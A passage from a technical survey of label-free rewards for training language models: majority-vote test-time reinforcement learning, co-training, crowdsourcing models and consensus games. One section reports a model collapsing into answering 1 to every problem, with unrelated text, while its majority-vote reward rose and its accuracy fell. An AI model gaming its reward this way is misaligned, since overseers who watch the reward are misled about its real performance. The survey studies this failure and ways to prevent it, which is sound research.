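Taking more samples makes this worse. With 64 samples instead of 16, the chance that 12 leads the first vote falls from 23% to about 11%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two sources of error. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or the samples may happen to favor a different answer. More samples reduce only the second. On a yes/no question that a model gets right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time with 15 samples and about 95% with 63. If the model is right 40% of the time, these figures fall to 21% and 5%.

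The same paper concludes that, in general, nobody can identify the first kind of error without outside information. Its proposed method addresses only the second kind, by making more cautious updates when the votes are divided. The method matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 tests, but it would treat a nearly unanimous wrong answer as highly reliable.

### Gains

Majority-vote training works very well on many benchmarks. Zuo and colleagues' results include tests on MATH-500 and AMC, which consist of mathematics problems, and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

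| Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | MATH-500 | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | AIME 2024 | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo, instruction-trained | AIME 2024 | 0.8% | 0% |

Training did more than teach the model to give its original majority answer every time. Before training, the majority answer from 64 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500. Afterward it was right on 85.2%, and even single attempts were right more often than the original majority answer. The learning curve on MATH-500 was close to that of training on the same questions with gold labels, and training on one benchmark also improved results on others.

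Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this to "lucky hits", in which the label is wrong but a wrong attempt still correctly receives 0 because it gives a different answer. On AIME 2024, the majority was at first right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because the model's wrong answers were widely scattered. If two of sixteen attempts agree on a wrong answer, one is right and the other thirteen all give different wrong answers, those thirteen receive the correct reward, compared with only four in the 7-to-5 example.

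Some of the gain may come from the model finishing its answers within the length limit. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, training shortened a smaller Qwen model's responses from 2,339 to 624 tokens (words or parts of words). A response that reaches the 3,072-token limit before giving a final answer counts as wrong. The gains also shrank with difficulty, from 45 percentage points on the easiest level to 17 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of knowledge about the harder problems.

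### Collapse into one answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same kind of reward on larger sets of problems and tested it on other problems. With two of the three training sets, its accuracy rose about as high as with gold labels. With the third, 17,398 difficult problems called DAPO, accuracy also rose quickly at first, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with gold labels kept improving.

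The majority-vote reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so someone watching only the reward would have thought the model was improving. After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every problem, along with unrelated text. Its entire response to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage" and the answer 1.

This is the collapse to a constant answer described earlier, and it earns the highest possible reward. In the 7-to-5 example, the average reward would rise from 7/16 to 1.

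Shafayat and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model came to give the same answer on nearly every attempt at a given problem, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few problems, the model's answers to each one can quickly come to agree. All attempts at a problem then receive the same reward, so there is nothing more to learn. A large dataset keeps supplying new problems, and giving the same answer to every problem is a simple way to reach agreement on all of them.

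They tested three ways to prevent the collapse:

- *Stopping early.* Gold labels for 1% of DAPO were enough to find a good stopping point, since accuracy on different test sets peaked at about the same time.
- *Fixed labels.* They took the majority answers of the untrained model and kept them as labels throughout. Training was stable and reached similar accuracy, because the model could no longer earn rewards by changing the vote.
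- *Easier problems.* They trained on the easiest third of DAPO, and accuracy did not collapse in three passes through the data. Choosing the problems with the clearest majorities worked without gold labels.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes similar collapses and likewise separates the reward from the model being trained. It also adds supervision from a second view of the data.

Other failures are less complete. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with TTRL, its accuracy on Minerva, a set of physics-based math problems, peaked at 14.5% and then fell substantially. Their method, described below, reached 41.6%.

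### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Training on the majority answer often works, even though wrong votes would seem to reinforce themselves. Wilson and colleagues argue that questions should not be considered one at a time, because each training step combines many questions and changes weights that affect all of them. With 64 to 128 questions per step, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

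They examined 76 questions from the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base on which the majority answer was wrong. The update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these questions. The other questions in the batch helped almost exactly as much as they would have with gold labels.

#### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues write the update from majority-vote rewards as

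majority-vote update = (1 − β) × gold update + misdirection,

where the misdirection is at right angles to the gold update. The number β measures shrinkage, the part of the gold update that is missing. Shrinkage alone only makes the step smaller, so misdirection is the more serious problem. After 20 training steps, β was 0.02 and the misdirection was 0.24 times as large as the gold update, which turned the combined update by about 14 degrees.

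Whether misdirection matters depends on how the errors from different questions add up. If B errors of equal size point in unrelated directions, their sum grows in proportion to √B, like the distance covered by someone who takes random steps. If they share a direction, the sum eventually grows in proportion to B, as the gold update does. For errors of the same average size as the gold contributions, the formula is

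misdirection² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority, ρₑ is the average cosine between the errors on two questions, and ρ is that average for the gold contributions. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and −1 means opposite directions. The table uses ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.022, which is close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured.

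| Questions per step | Misdirection if errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0) | Misdirection if errors share a direction (ρₑ = 0.022) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Larger batches almost eliminate unrelated errors, but shared errors leave a misdirection of about 0.3 however large the batch is. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between errors was at most 0.0004 before training, about what a random reward produces.

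#### Measurements on five models

Wilson and colleagues compared the two updates by calculating how each response would change the model's weights, then combining these changes using either majority-vote or gold rewards. Even two gold updates differ if they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions into halves and compared the majority-vote update from one half with the gold update from the other. The last column corrects for the variation between questions.

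| Model | Gold with gold | Majority vote with gold | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The correction divides the second column by the geometric mean of the gold-with-gold cosine and the corresponding majority-with-majority cosine. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1. Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error. So on all five models, majority-vote rewards on average push the weights in the same direction as gold rewards.

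These figures exclude questions where the attempts were all right or all wrong, because gold rewards are then equal and produce no update. Majority-vote rewards still produce an update when all the attempts are wrong but their answers differ. When the researchers included these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but the misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Questions that a model never gets right therefore add considerable noise.

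#### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

The comparison of random and length-based errors tests whether shared errors are the problem. All results in the table are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold with random errors | 10% | 1.00 |
| Gold with random errors | 31% | 1.04 |
| Gold with errors based on length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Gold with errors based on length | 31% | −0.13 |
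| Majority vote | 8% | 1.00 |
| Match with one randomly chosen attempt | 19% | 0.96 |

A reward that favors the same kind of response on every question makes errors that are shared across questions. For example, rewarding answers that match a randomly chosen attempt favors frequent answers on every question, whereas majority voting differs from the gold reward only on questions where the majority is wrong. Random errors at a rate of 31% harmed the direction less than length-based errors at 10%, so a designer who measures only the error rate can choose the worse signal.

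### Flipping every reward reverses the update

Wilson and colleagues also prove that random errors only shrink the expected update. Suppose each gold reward r, which is 0 or 1, changes to 1 − r with probability e. Its expected value becomes

(1 − e) × r + e × (1 − r) = (1 − 2e) × r + e.

Training subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant e. The expected update is therefore 1 − 2e times the gold update. With e = 0.3, it is 40% as large as the gold update and points in the same direction.

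They state this result for e below ½, but the algebra also holds for larger values. At e = ½ the expected update is zero. At e = 1, where every reward is flipped, it is −1 times the gold update, so training pushes the model away from the correct answers as strongly as the original rewards would push it toward them.

On yes/no questions, flipping the label also flips the reward for every attempt. A model that answers each question correctly in most attempts would therefore get the same update from majority voting as from the correct labels, while a model that answers each question wrongly in most attempts would get the opposite of the correct update. Swapping "yes" and "no" turns one model's attempts into the other's but leaves every majority-vote reward unchanged, so these rewards can't be used to tell the two models apart.

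More realistically, the majority may be wrong on some share e of the questions. If these questions are otherwise like the rest, the expected update is again 1 − 2e times the gold update, so it points in the right direction as long as e is below ½. But if 20% of the majorities are wrong, all on questions about common misconceptions, the update for the whole batch could still be mostly right while making the model worse on those questions. When there are more than two possible answers, a wrong majority reverses only some of the rewards, as in the 7-to-5 example.

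### Limits of the cancellation result

Two kinds of reward can push a model in the same direction at each step and still lead to different results after many steps. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of reward on the same questions. After 20 steps, majority accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with gold rewards. In a separate comparison after ten steps, doubling the batch size did not close the gap.

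The training corrected some wrong majority answers on questions outside the training set. Of 66 hard problems where the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 steps, about three times the rate expected from resampling alone. Of the 68 where it was right, 3 had a wrong majority answer after training. This supports the idea that a model can learn from some questions how to answer others.

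Errors from different steps were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the gold updates. But the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect trouble when training repeats the same questions until their errors add up, in addition to trouble from shared misconceptions. TTRL repeats its questions, training for 80 episodes on AIME 2024.

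They list several other limits. All their training runs were short and used one model, and they did not analyze training after step 15, when the model's outputs became much more random. Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so results on them may overstate how good a reward is. The optimizer also rescales the updates, which could change their directions.

The results therefore don't contradict the collapse on DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues trained for far longer and used only 16 questions per step. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared part of the gold update outweighs the question-specific part only in batches of more than 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model. The smaller batches may have contributed to the collapse, but neither group tested this.

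Wilson and colleagues found that, at step 20, fixed labels from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as labels from the current model, but supplied only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for current labels. Shafayat and colleagues nevertheless reached similar accuracy with fixed labels. Both can be true because smaller updates in roughly the right direction can reach the same accuracy more slowly.

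### Repairs to the vote

Yang and colleagues distinguish between rewards derived from the model itself and rewards based on an environment, such as the result of running a program. This distinction also helps compare three fixes from 2026.

| Repair | Brings in outside information? | Result in the 7-to-5 example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain when the majority is weak | No | Neither 15 nor 12 becomes the label |
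| Weight votes by reasoning similarity and confidence | No | 12 wins if its attempts support one another strongly enough |
| Check attempts with tools | Yes | 12 wins if one of its attempts passes the check and no others do |

#### Abstaining

Yan and colleagues accept a majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the second answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the example, the answer 15 has 43.75% of the votes, but it leads by exactly 12.5 points, so it fails the second condition.

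Weak majorities are especially harmful because many training methods divide the rewards by their standard deviation. If a share f of the attempts receives the reward, each of those attempts gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f). The weight is 1.1 when seven of sixteen attempts are rewarded and 2.6 when two are, so each attempt in a small majority has more influence.

The method also penalizes answers with less than 12.5% of the votes if the model was relatively uncertain while producing them. In the experiments, these answers were almost always wrong. Without this penalty, a small Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 8.4% to 1.2%.

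Penalizing rare answers can still help a wrong majority. In the example, it would make the four single answers less likely and both 15 and 12 more likely. If the single answers disappeared and the ratio of 7 to 5 stayed the same, 15 would have 58% of the votes and 12 would have 42%. That lead would be large enough for 15 to become the label.

With 32 attempts per question, abstaining raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025 from TTRL's 16.8% to 26.9%. But it reduced the smaller model's accuracy on Minerva from 31.6% to 29.5%. Yan and colleagues explain that this model's answers were so scattered that it rarely received a positive label. The thresholds also don't exclude a popular wrong answer, since one that wins by 12 votes to 4 passes easily.

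#### Reasoning similarity and confidence

*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) counts attempts with the same answer as support for one another. The support is stronger if their reasoning uses similar wording and if the model assigned high probability to the words it wrote. The method then uses replicator dynamics, the evolutionary model from the discussion of peer prediction, to find the group with the most support.

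Without the confidence weights, a correct group of n attempts beats a larger wrong group of m only if its average support is more than (m − 1)/(n − 1) times the wrong group's. For 5 correct attempts against 7 wrong ones, the required ratio is 6/4, or 1.5. Confidence weights can lower or raise this ratio. If the correct attempts have twice the weight, it falls to 0.75, so the correct group can win even with somewhat weaker support. If the wrong attempts have twice the weight, it rises to 3.

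Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, this method improved accuracy by an average of 21.7 percentage points, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. But on GPQA, the smallest mathematics model reached only 23.6% with the new method, compared with 27.6% with voting.

Several related methods also use more of the model's output than the majority answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards useful information about less common answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses the model's confidence at each token. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) rewards attempts whose intermediate steps already point to their final answer. With this method, a small Llama model scored 51.2% on a mathematics benchmark, versus 51.8% when trained with gold labels.

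Such methods can help because correct answers often come with confidence and steady reasoning. Yan and colleagues, for example, found that correct attempts had lower average uncertainty on all four benchmarks they checked. But this relation is not guaranteed to hold for a new question, and a familiar misconception may produce confident, similar explanations.

#### Checking with tools

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds a second model that turns each attempt into a short computer program. If the program's result matches the attempt's answer, that attempt counts as several votes. Five votes worked best for one model. In the 7-to-5 example, one verified attempt for 12 would put 12 ahead by 9 votes to 7. If the check also wrongly approved two attempts for 15, the answer 15 would win with 15 votes to 9.

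Such mistakes were common because the verifier was right only about 73% of the time, so extra votes worked better than discarding every failed attempt. The method beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons and raised one small model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 20.8%. With a very weak verifier, however, the labels became less stable than with plain voting. Letting the trained model use tools in its own attempts and then taking a vote reduced accuracy.

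The largest improvement was on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. TTRL reduced accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checking with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. In one puzzle, A says B is a knave, and B says they are of different types. The only solution is that A is a knave and B is a knight. If we swap the labels, A and B are still of different types, so B is now a knave who told the truth, and the solver rejects the answer.

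The solver can check only the constraints it receives, so if the verifier and the model being trained misinterpret a problem in the same way, the calculation can confirm their shared error.

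## What fixes the labels: trusted examples, accuracy assumptions and prior meaning

If relabeling the answers leaves a score unchanged, its designer needs an anchor, which is information from outside the score that fixes what each label means. A program that applies the ordinary meaning of "and" or a tool that checks a model's calculations can serve as an anchor, but each works only for some kinds of question. Designers can also use trusted labels, assume that most sources are right more often than wrong, rely on the meanings a model learned in pretraining, or check a random sample of answers.

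### A few trusted labels

Suppose a label-free method has sorted yes/no questions into two groups, and 80% of its answers are correct under the right reading of the groups. To choose between the two readings, someone finds the correct answers to a few randomly chosen questions and keeps the reading that matches most of them. They choose wrongly if the method happened to get most of those questions wrong. With five trusted labels, the chance of this is

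10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058.

The table gives the chance of choosing the wrong sign for methods of different accuracy.

| Trusted labels | 60% accurate | 80% accurate | 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 32% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| 11 | 25% | 1.2% | less than 0.001% |
| 21 | 17% | 0.1% | less than 0.001% |

A wrong choice turns 80% accuracy into 20%, so the expected accuracy is 68% with one label, 76.5% with five and 79.3% with eleven. The survey *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes a 1995 analysis by Castelli and Cover in which the extra error likewise shrinks exponentially as labels are added. They assumed unlimited unlabeled data, so labels were needed only to determine which name belonged to which of the two groups.

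The calculation assumes that the trusted labels are correct and typical of the questions the method will face. If a random 10% of them are wrong, the chance of choosing the wrong sign with five labels rises from 5.8% to 11%. Labels from an easier task help only if the method has the same sign on both tasks.

### When one label is enough

Research on co-training shows when a single label can be enough. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, studied items that have two separate descriptions. Their example was a program that finds the home pages of university courses, using the text of each page and the text of the links that point to it. They trained a classifier on each description, and each classifier labeled new pages for both to learn from.

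In their theory, either description is enough to classify a page, so the two correct classifiers always agree. Wrong classifiers could agree too, but an independence condition rules out nearly all of them. It requires that, among course pages and separately among other pages, a page's text gives no information about the text of its links.

Suppose one classifier says "course" for a share a of the real course pages and the other for a share b. If the descriptions are independent, the classifiers disagree on a share

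a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

of those pages. This is zero only if a and b are both 0 or both 1. Classifiers that always agree must therefore give all course pages the same label, and by the same argument all other pages the same label. Only four possibilities remain: the correct labels, the flipped labels, "course" for everything and "course" for nothing.

The condition even excludes labels that follow a different property. Suppose some pages were in English and others in Spanish, each with links in the same language as the page. Two classifiers could agree perfectly by sorting pages by language. But the text of a page would help predict the text of its links, so the two descriptions would not be independent.

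#### Choosing the sign with a weak clue

Blum and Mitchell proved that, under this condition, a weak initial clue and unlabeled data are enough to learn an accurate classifier, provided that type of classifier can be learned from randomly mislabeled data. Their example of a clue is the word "handouts", used to identify course pages. In their data, 22% of the pages were course pages. Suppose "handouts" appears on 10% of all pages and half of those are course pages. The word then misses 77% of course pages and wrongly includes 6% of other pages, but it is still useful because the two error rates add up to less than 100%.

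If only a tenth of the pages with "handouts" were course pages, the error rates would be 95% and 12%, which add up to more than 100%, so the clue would point toward the flipped labels.

Blum and Mitchell started with 12 labeled pages and several hundred unlabeled ones. Co-training reduced the combined classifier's average error over five runs from 11.1% to 5.0%. They caution that they tested only one dataset and one task.

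#### Learning from a single example

Balcan and Blum (2009), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, removed the need for an initial clue when the classifier is a linear separator, which divides the data with a flat boundary. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. It generates many random separators. With enough of them, at least one is very likely to be a weak but useful clue.
2. It improves each one by co-training on unlabeled data.
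3. Among the results that do not give nearly everything the same label, it keeps the one whose answers on the two descriptions agree most often.
4. It uses one labeled example to choose between this classifier and its flip.

One labeled example is enough because the unlabeled data have already made the classifier almost perfect, except that its two labels may be swapped. If it is 99% accurate with the labels the right way round, using one random labeled example to orient them gets them backwards 1% of the time. For the 80% accurate method, this would happen 20% of the time. If the classes are so uneven that the third step finds no good candidate, the algorithm instead chooses between giving every example one label and giving every example the other.

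The proof requires true independence. *Efficient Co-Training of Linear Separators under Weak Dependence* (2017) relaxes this requirement but still needs one labeled example to tell which class is which.

Independence also reduces the number of labels needed when there are no unlabeled data, so part of co-training's saving comes from the assumption itself. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2011) showed that supervised learning needs roughly √(d₁d₂/ε) labels under the co-training assumptions and d/ε without those assumptions, where ε is the permitted error and d, d₁ and d₂ measure the complexity of the classifiers. If all three complexities are 100 and the permitted error is 1%, this is about 1,000 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

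Such a strong assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. Blum and Mitchell remark that their theorem could be read as showing why independence is not so plausible for web pages. Independence is even less plausible for two copies of a language model, which tend to make the same mistakes.

### More classes and separate topics

With more than two classes, labels are needed to match each group to its class. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) compares this to collecting a full set of coupons that arrive at random. Even if the unlabeled data have been separated perfectly into K equally common classes, someone has to label roughly K log K random examples to see every class.

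The last class can be identified by elimination, so the average number of labels needed is one for two classes, about four for four and about 19 for ten. A designer who can choose which examples to label needs only nine for ten classes, one from each group except the last. Groups that mix classes require more labels. In their experiments, Dan and colleagues found that choosing the most probable assignment for all groups together worked better than taking a majority vote within each group.

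More trusted labels are also needed if the labels for different topics can flip separately. Blum and Mitchell represent this as a graph that links two items whenever the agreement condition forces them to have the same label. Each connected part of the graph needs its own trusted label, because a label in one part gives no information about the others.

Suppose there are ten such topics and the method is 80% accurate on each under the right reading. With five labels per topic, there is a 45% chance that at least one topic ends up with the wrong sign. With eleven per topic, the chance is 11%. If someone instead labels 20 randomly chosen questions and the topics are equally common, about 12% of new questions will, on average, belong to a topic with no label.

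Majority-vote rewards are the extreme case, because the answers to each question can be renamed independently. So a trusted answer to one question helps with another only if the model learns something from it that applies to both.

### Assuming that sources beat chance

A designer who has several sources but no trusted labels can assume that the sources are right more often than wrong. A standard model for combining annotators' answers depends on such an assumption. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) traces the model to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers.

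The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every item has a hidden true label. Each annotator has fixed probabilities of reporting each label when a given label is true, and the annotators' errors are independent once the true label is known. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that anyone who knew these probabilities could calculate the most likely true labels from the annotators' answers. In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated from the same answers, so Dawid and Skene's method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the annotators' reliability.

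#### Two solutions for the same answers

The flip is easy to see in a simplified version in which an annotator's accuracy is the same for true and false statements. Write s = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that s is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Annotators i and j then agree with probability

(1 + sᵢsⱼ)/2.

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of statements, Ann and Carol on 66%, and Ben and Carol on 62%. The products of their values of s are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that include Ann and dividing by the third gives the square of her value:

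0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

Taking the square root gives two possible values for Ann's s, 0.8 and −0.8. With 0.8, the three annotators are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate. With −0.8, they are 10%, 20% and 30% accurate. If we also swap "true" and "false" in the hidden labels, the second solution gives every pattern of answers the same probability as the first. More data would therefore make the estimated agreement rates more precise without showing which solution is correct.

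Knowing that Ann does better than chance is enough to choose the first solution, even if Ben or Carol does worse than chance. If Carol agreed with Ann on only 34% of statements, for example, the model would estimate Carol's accuracy at 30% and treat each of her answers as evidence for the opposite answer.

Algorithms often rely on the accuracy assumption when choosing their starting point. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) analyzes a procedure that begins with the majority answers, then repeatedly updates its estimates of the workers' accuracy and of the labels. If most workers are usually right, this start favors the correct solution over the one with flipped labels.

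This calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If three copies of a language model agree with one another on 98% of questions, it gives an estimated accuracy of 99% for each. But the copies might share many errors, and their agreement on those wrong answers would raise the estimate.

#### Scoring forecasts without knowing the outcome

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) uses one person's report in place of the truth when scoring another's forecast, then corrects for the errors in that report. Suppose the report is wrong with probability e, whether the statement is true or false. The corrected score is

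[(1 − e) × score if the report is right − e × score if the report is wrong] / (1 − 2e).

One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. Someone who gives a statement a 90% probability of being true scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. With e = 0.2, the corrected score is about −0.26 if the other person reports "true" and 1.08 if they report "false". When the statement is true, the corrected score averages 0.01, the same score the designer would give if they knew the truth.

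If the other person is wrong 80% of the time but the designer still uses e = 0.2, the average becomes 0.81, which is the score the forecast should get if the statement were false. Estimating e from the reports alone doesn't prevent this, because e and 1 − e fit the reports equally well once "true" and "false" are swapped. If the error rates differ for true and false statements, the designer has to assume that the two rates add up to less than 1, as with the clue in co-training.

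*Replication Markets* (2020) reports a test of surrogate scoring in a project where people forecast whether scientific findings would replicate. Some of the questions would never have a known outcome. The researchers acknowledge that without the true outcomes, they can't say much about whether the scores identified the best forecasters.

Peer loss, introduced in *Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2019), uses a similar assumption to train a classifier and doesn't require knowing the error rates. It takes the classifier's loss on an item with its noisy label and subtracts the loss on a random item paired with an unrelated label, much as the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule subtracts chance matches.

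Suppose half the statements are true and 20% of the labels are wrong. A perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of the labels and with 50% of labels taken from unrelated statements, so its peer loss is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A classifier that always gives the opposite answer has a peer loss of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Training minimizes peer loss, so it favors the perfect classifier. If 80% of the labels are wrong, the two losses are swapped and training favors the opposite classifier. Liu and Guo prove that their method finds an optimal or nearly optimal classifier under conditions they call mild. In this example, training favors the perfect classifier only if fewer than half the labels are wrong.

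#### Questions that most people get wrong

Sources can beat chance on average and still be wrong about a particular question. Suppose 20 annotators are each 80% accurate overall, but 13 of them believe that the color red makes bulls angry. A Dawid-Skene model that treats their errors as independent multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 for each vote. If both answers start out equally likely, the misconception's six-vote lead gives it odds of 4⁶, or about 4,000 to 1. With 100 annotators split in the same proportion, the odds would be even higher.

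Surrogate scoring also penalizes people who know the correct answer when 65% of reports on this question are wrong but e is set to 0.2. Lower scores are better, and someone certain of the correct answer averages 0.75, while someone certain of the misconception averages 0.25.

A designer could estimate annotators' accuracy separately for each topic, to allow for annotators who are unreliable about common misconceptions. But the labels could then be flipped in each topic independently, so each topic would need its own trusted label or an assumption that annotators are more accurate than chance on that topic.

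### Meaning carried over from pretraining

A pretrained model usually associates "correct" with correct answers, and a designer can penalize the model for moving too far from those associations during training. ICM uses the same prior knowledge without a penalty. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) relies on this knowledge to choose among a language model's possible answers without training the model.

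Their game has two players, a generator and a discriminator, both based on the same language model. A coin toss determines whether the generator should give a correct or an incorrect answer. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses the result of the toss. Both earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

When asked where Barack Obama was born, the generator could answer "Honolulu" if told to be correct and "Nairobi" if told to be incorrect. If the discriminator judges "Honolulu" correct and "Nairobi" incorrect, both players always earn 1. They also always earn 1 if both swap the cities, and neither can then gain by changing strategy alone.

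Jacob and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each player's payoff:

payoff = probability of a correct guess − λ × KL divergence from the player's initial answers.

The KL divergence measures how far the player's probabilities have moved from the language model's initial ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The players repeatedly adjust their answers in response to each other, and the final probabilities rank the candidate answers.

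#### How the starting answers decide the outcome

A simplified case with only two candidate answers, Honolulu and Nairobi, shows the penalty's effect. If both players initially give Honolulu a 70% probability of being correct, repeated best responses raise this to over 99% with λ = 0.1, the value Jacob and colleagues used in most experiments. The same happens for Nairobi if both players initially give it 70%.

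At this strength, the penalty doesn't remove the wrong solution. Even players who initially favored Honolulu would stay at 98% for Nairobi if they reached it, but their starting preference keeps them from reaching it. With λ = 0.5, these players have only one stable outcome, but it gives Honolulu just 81%. A stronger penalty thus protects better against a flip but allows less improvement.

#### Results

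The table shows accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks for LLaMA models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. "Contrast" compares an answer's probability when the prompt asks for a correct answer with its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one. This comparison supplies the generator's answers at the start of the game.

| Task and model | Generating answers | Contrast | Judging answers | Consensus Game |
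|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult school science (ARC Challenge, 7B) | 47.3% | 56.5% | 42.7% | 58.3% |
| Reading comprehension (RACE High, 13B) | 47.9% | 58.9% | 55.1% | 62.8% |
| Many academic subjects (MMLU, 7B) | 30.4% | 30.5% | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| Helpful, honest and harmless responses (HHH, 13B) | 60.2% | 57.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

The game gave the best result on the first two tasks, but contrast alone accounted for most of the improvement over generating answers. On HHH, seeking consensus with a weaker generator lowered the discriminator's score by eight percentage points. Different penalty strengths raised the result to 70.6%, but a designer without gold labels would not know which strengths to choose.

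On TruthfulQA, where pretraining may have taught the model the wrong answer, the method improved the 7-billion-parameter model by only about one point over ordinary generation. It improved the larger model by about six points, but the discriminator alone worked about as well.

#### Later versions

Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024), in *Truth or Deceit?*, changed the game so that the players succeed when they rank the candidate answers in the same order. They proved that n candidates give n! equilibria, which is 24 for four answers. Their method also starts from the language model's own probabilities and requires the generator to behave differently when asked for correct and incorrect answers. This prevents the generator from giving both requests the same response, but it could still swap the two responses, because swapping leaves the difference between them equally large.

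Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, object that a generator and a discriminator can earn rewards by agreeing on a false answer. They instead use several discriminators based on different language models and reward them using Kong's rule. They report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods. But Kong's rule rewards flipped answers as much as honest ones, so the method's protection against flipping comes from keeping each model's answers close to a reference policy that the designer assumes is truthful.

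The benefits may also shrink as models improve. *Wasserstein Equilibrium Decoding for Reliable Medical Visual Question Answering* (Hagen, Müller and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the ranking game to questions about medical images. On a set of radiology questions, it raised the accuracy of Qwen models with 2 and 4 billion parameters by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points but lowered that of the 8-billion-parameter model by 1.2 points.

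#### Fluent language can still change its meaning

The penalty has to protect the meaning of the answers, not just their style. "Yes" and "No" are equally good English, so a penalty for unnatural language would not stop a model from swapping them. For each question, the penalty must compare the model's answer with the one the original model would have given.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports on models trained to succeed at a translation game by exchanging messages. Rewarding text to which a language model assigned high probability made the messages somewhat more natural but did not preserve their meaning.

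In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), a speaker model described images to a listener model that trained with it. The speaker could choose only among fluent, accurate captions of the target image. Even so, the two models developed their own conventions, and human listeners identified the target significantly less often than the trained listener did.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies rewards for verified answers and proves that, for any limit on drift from human language, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. It does not establish how much reward a limit sacrifices in practice. With agreement-based rewards, losing some reward may even be desirable, because a constant answer or a shared error can earn more reward than a correct answer.

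### Random checks against known answers

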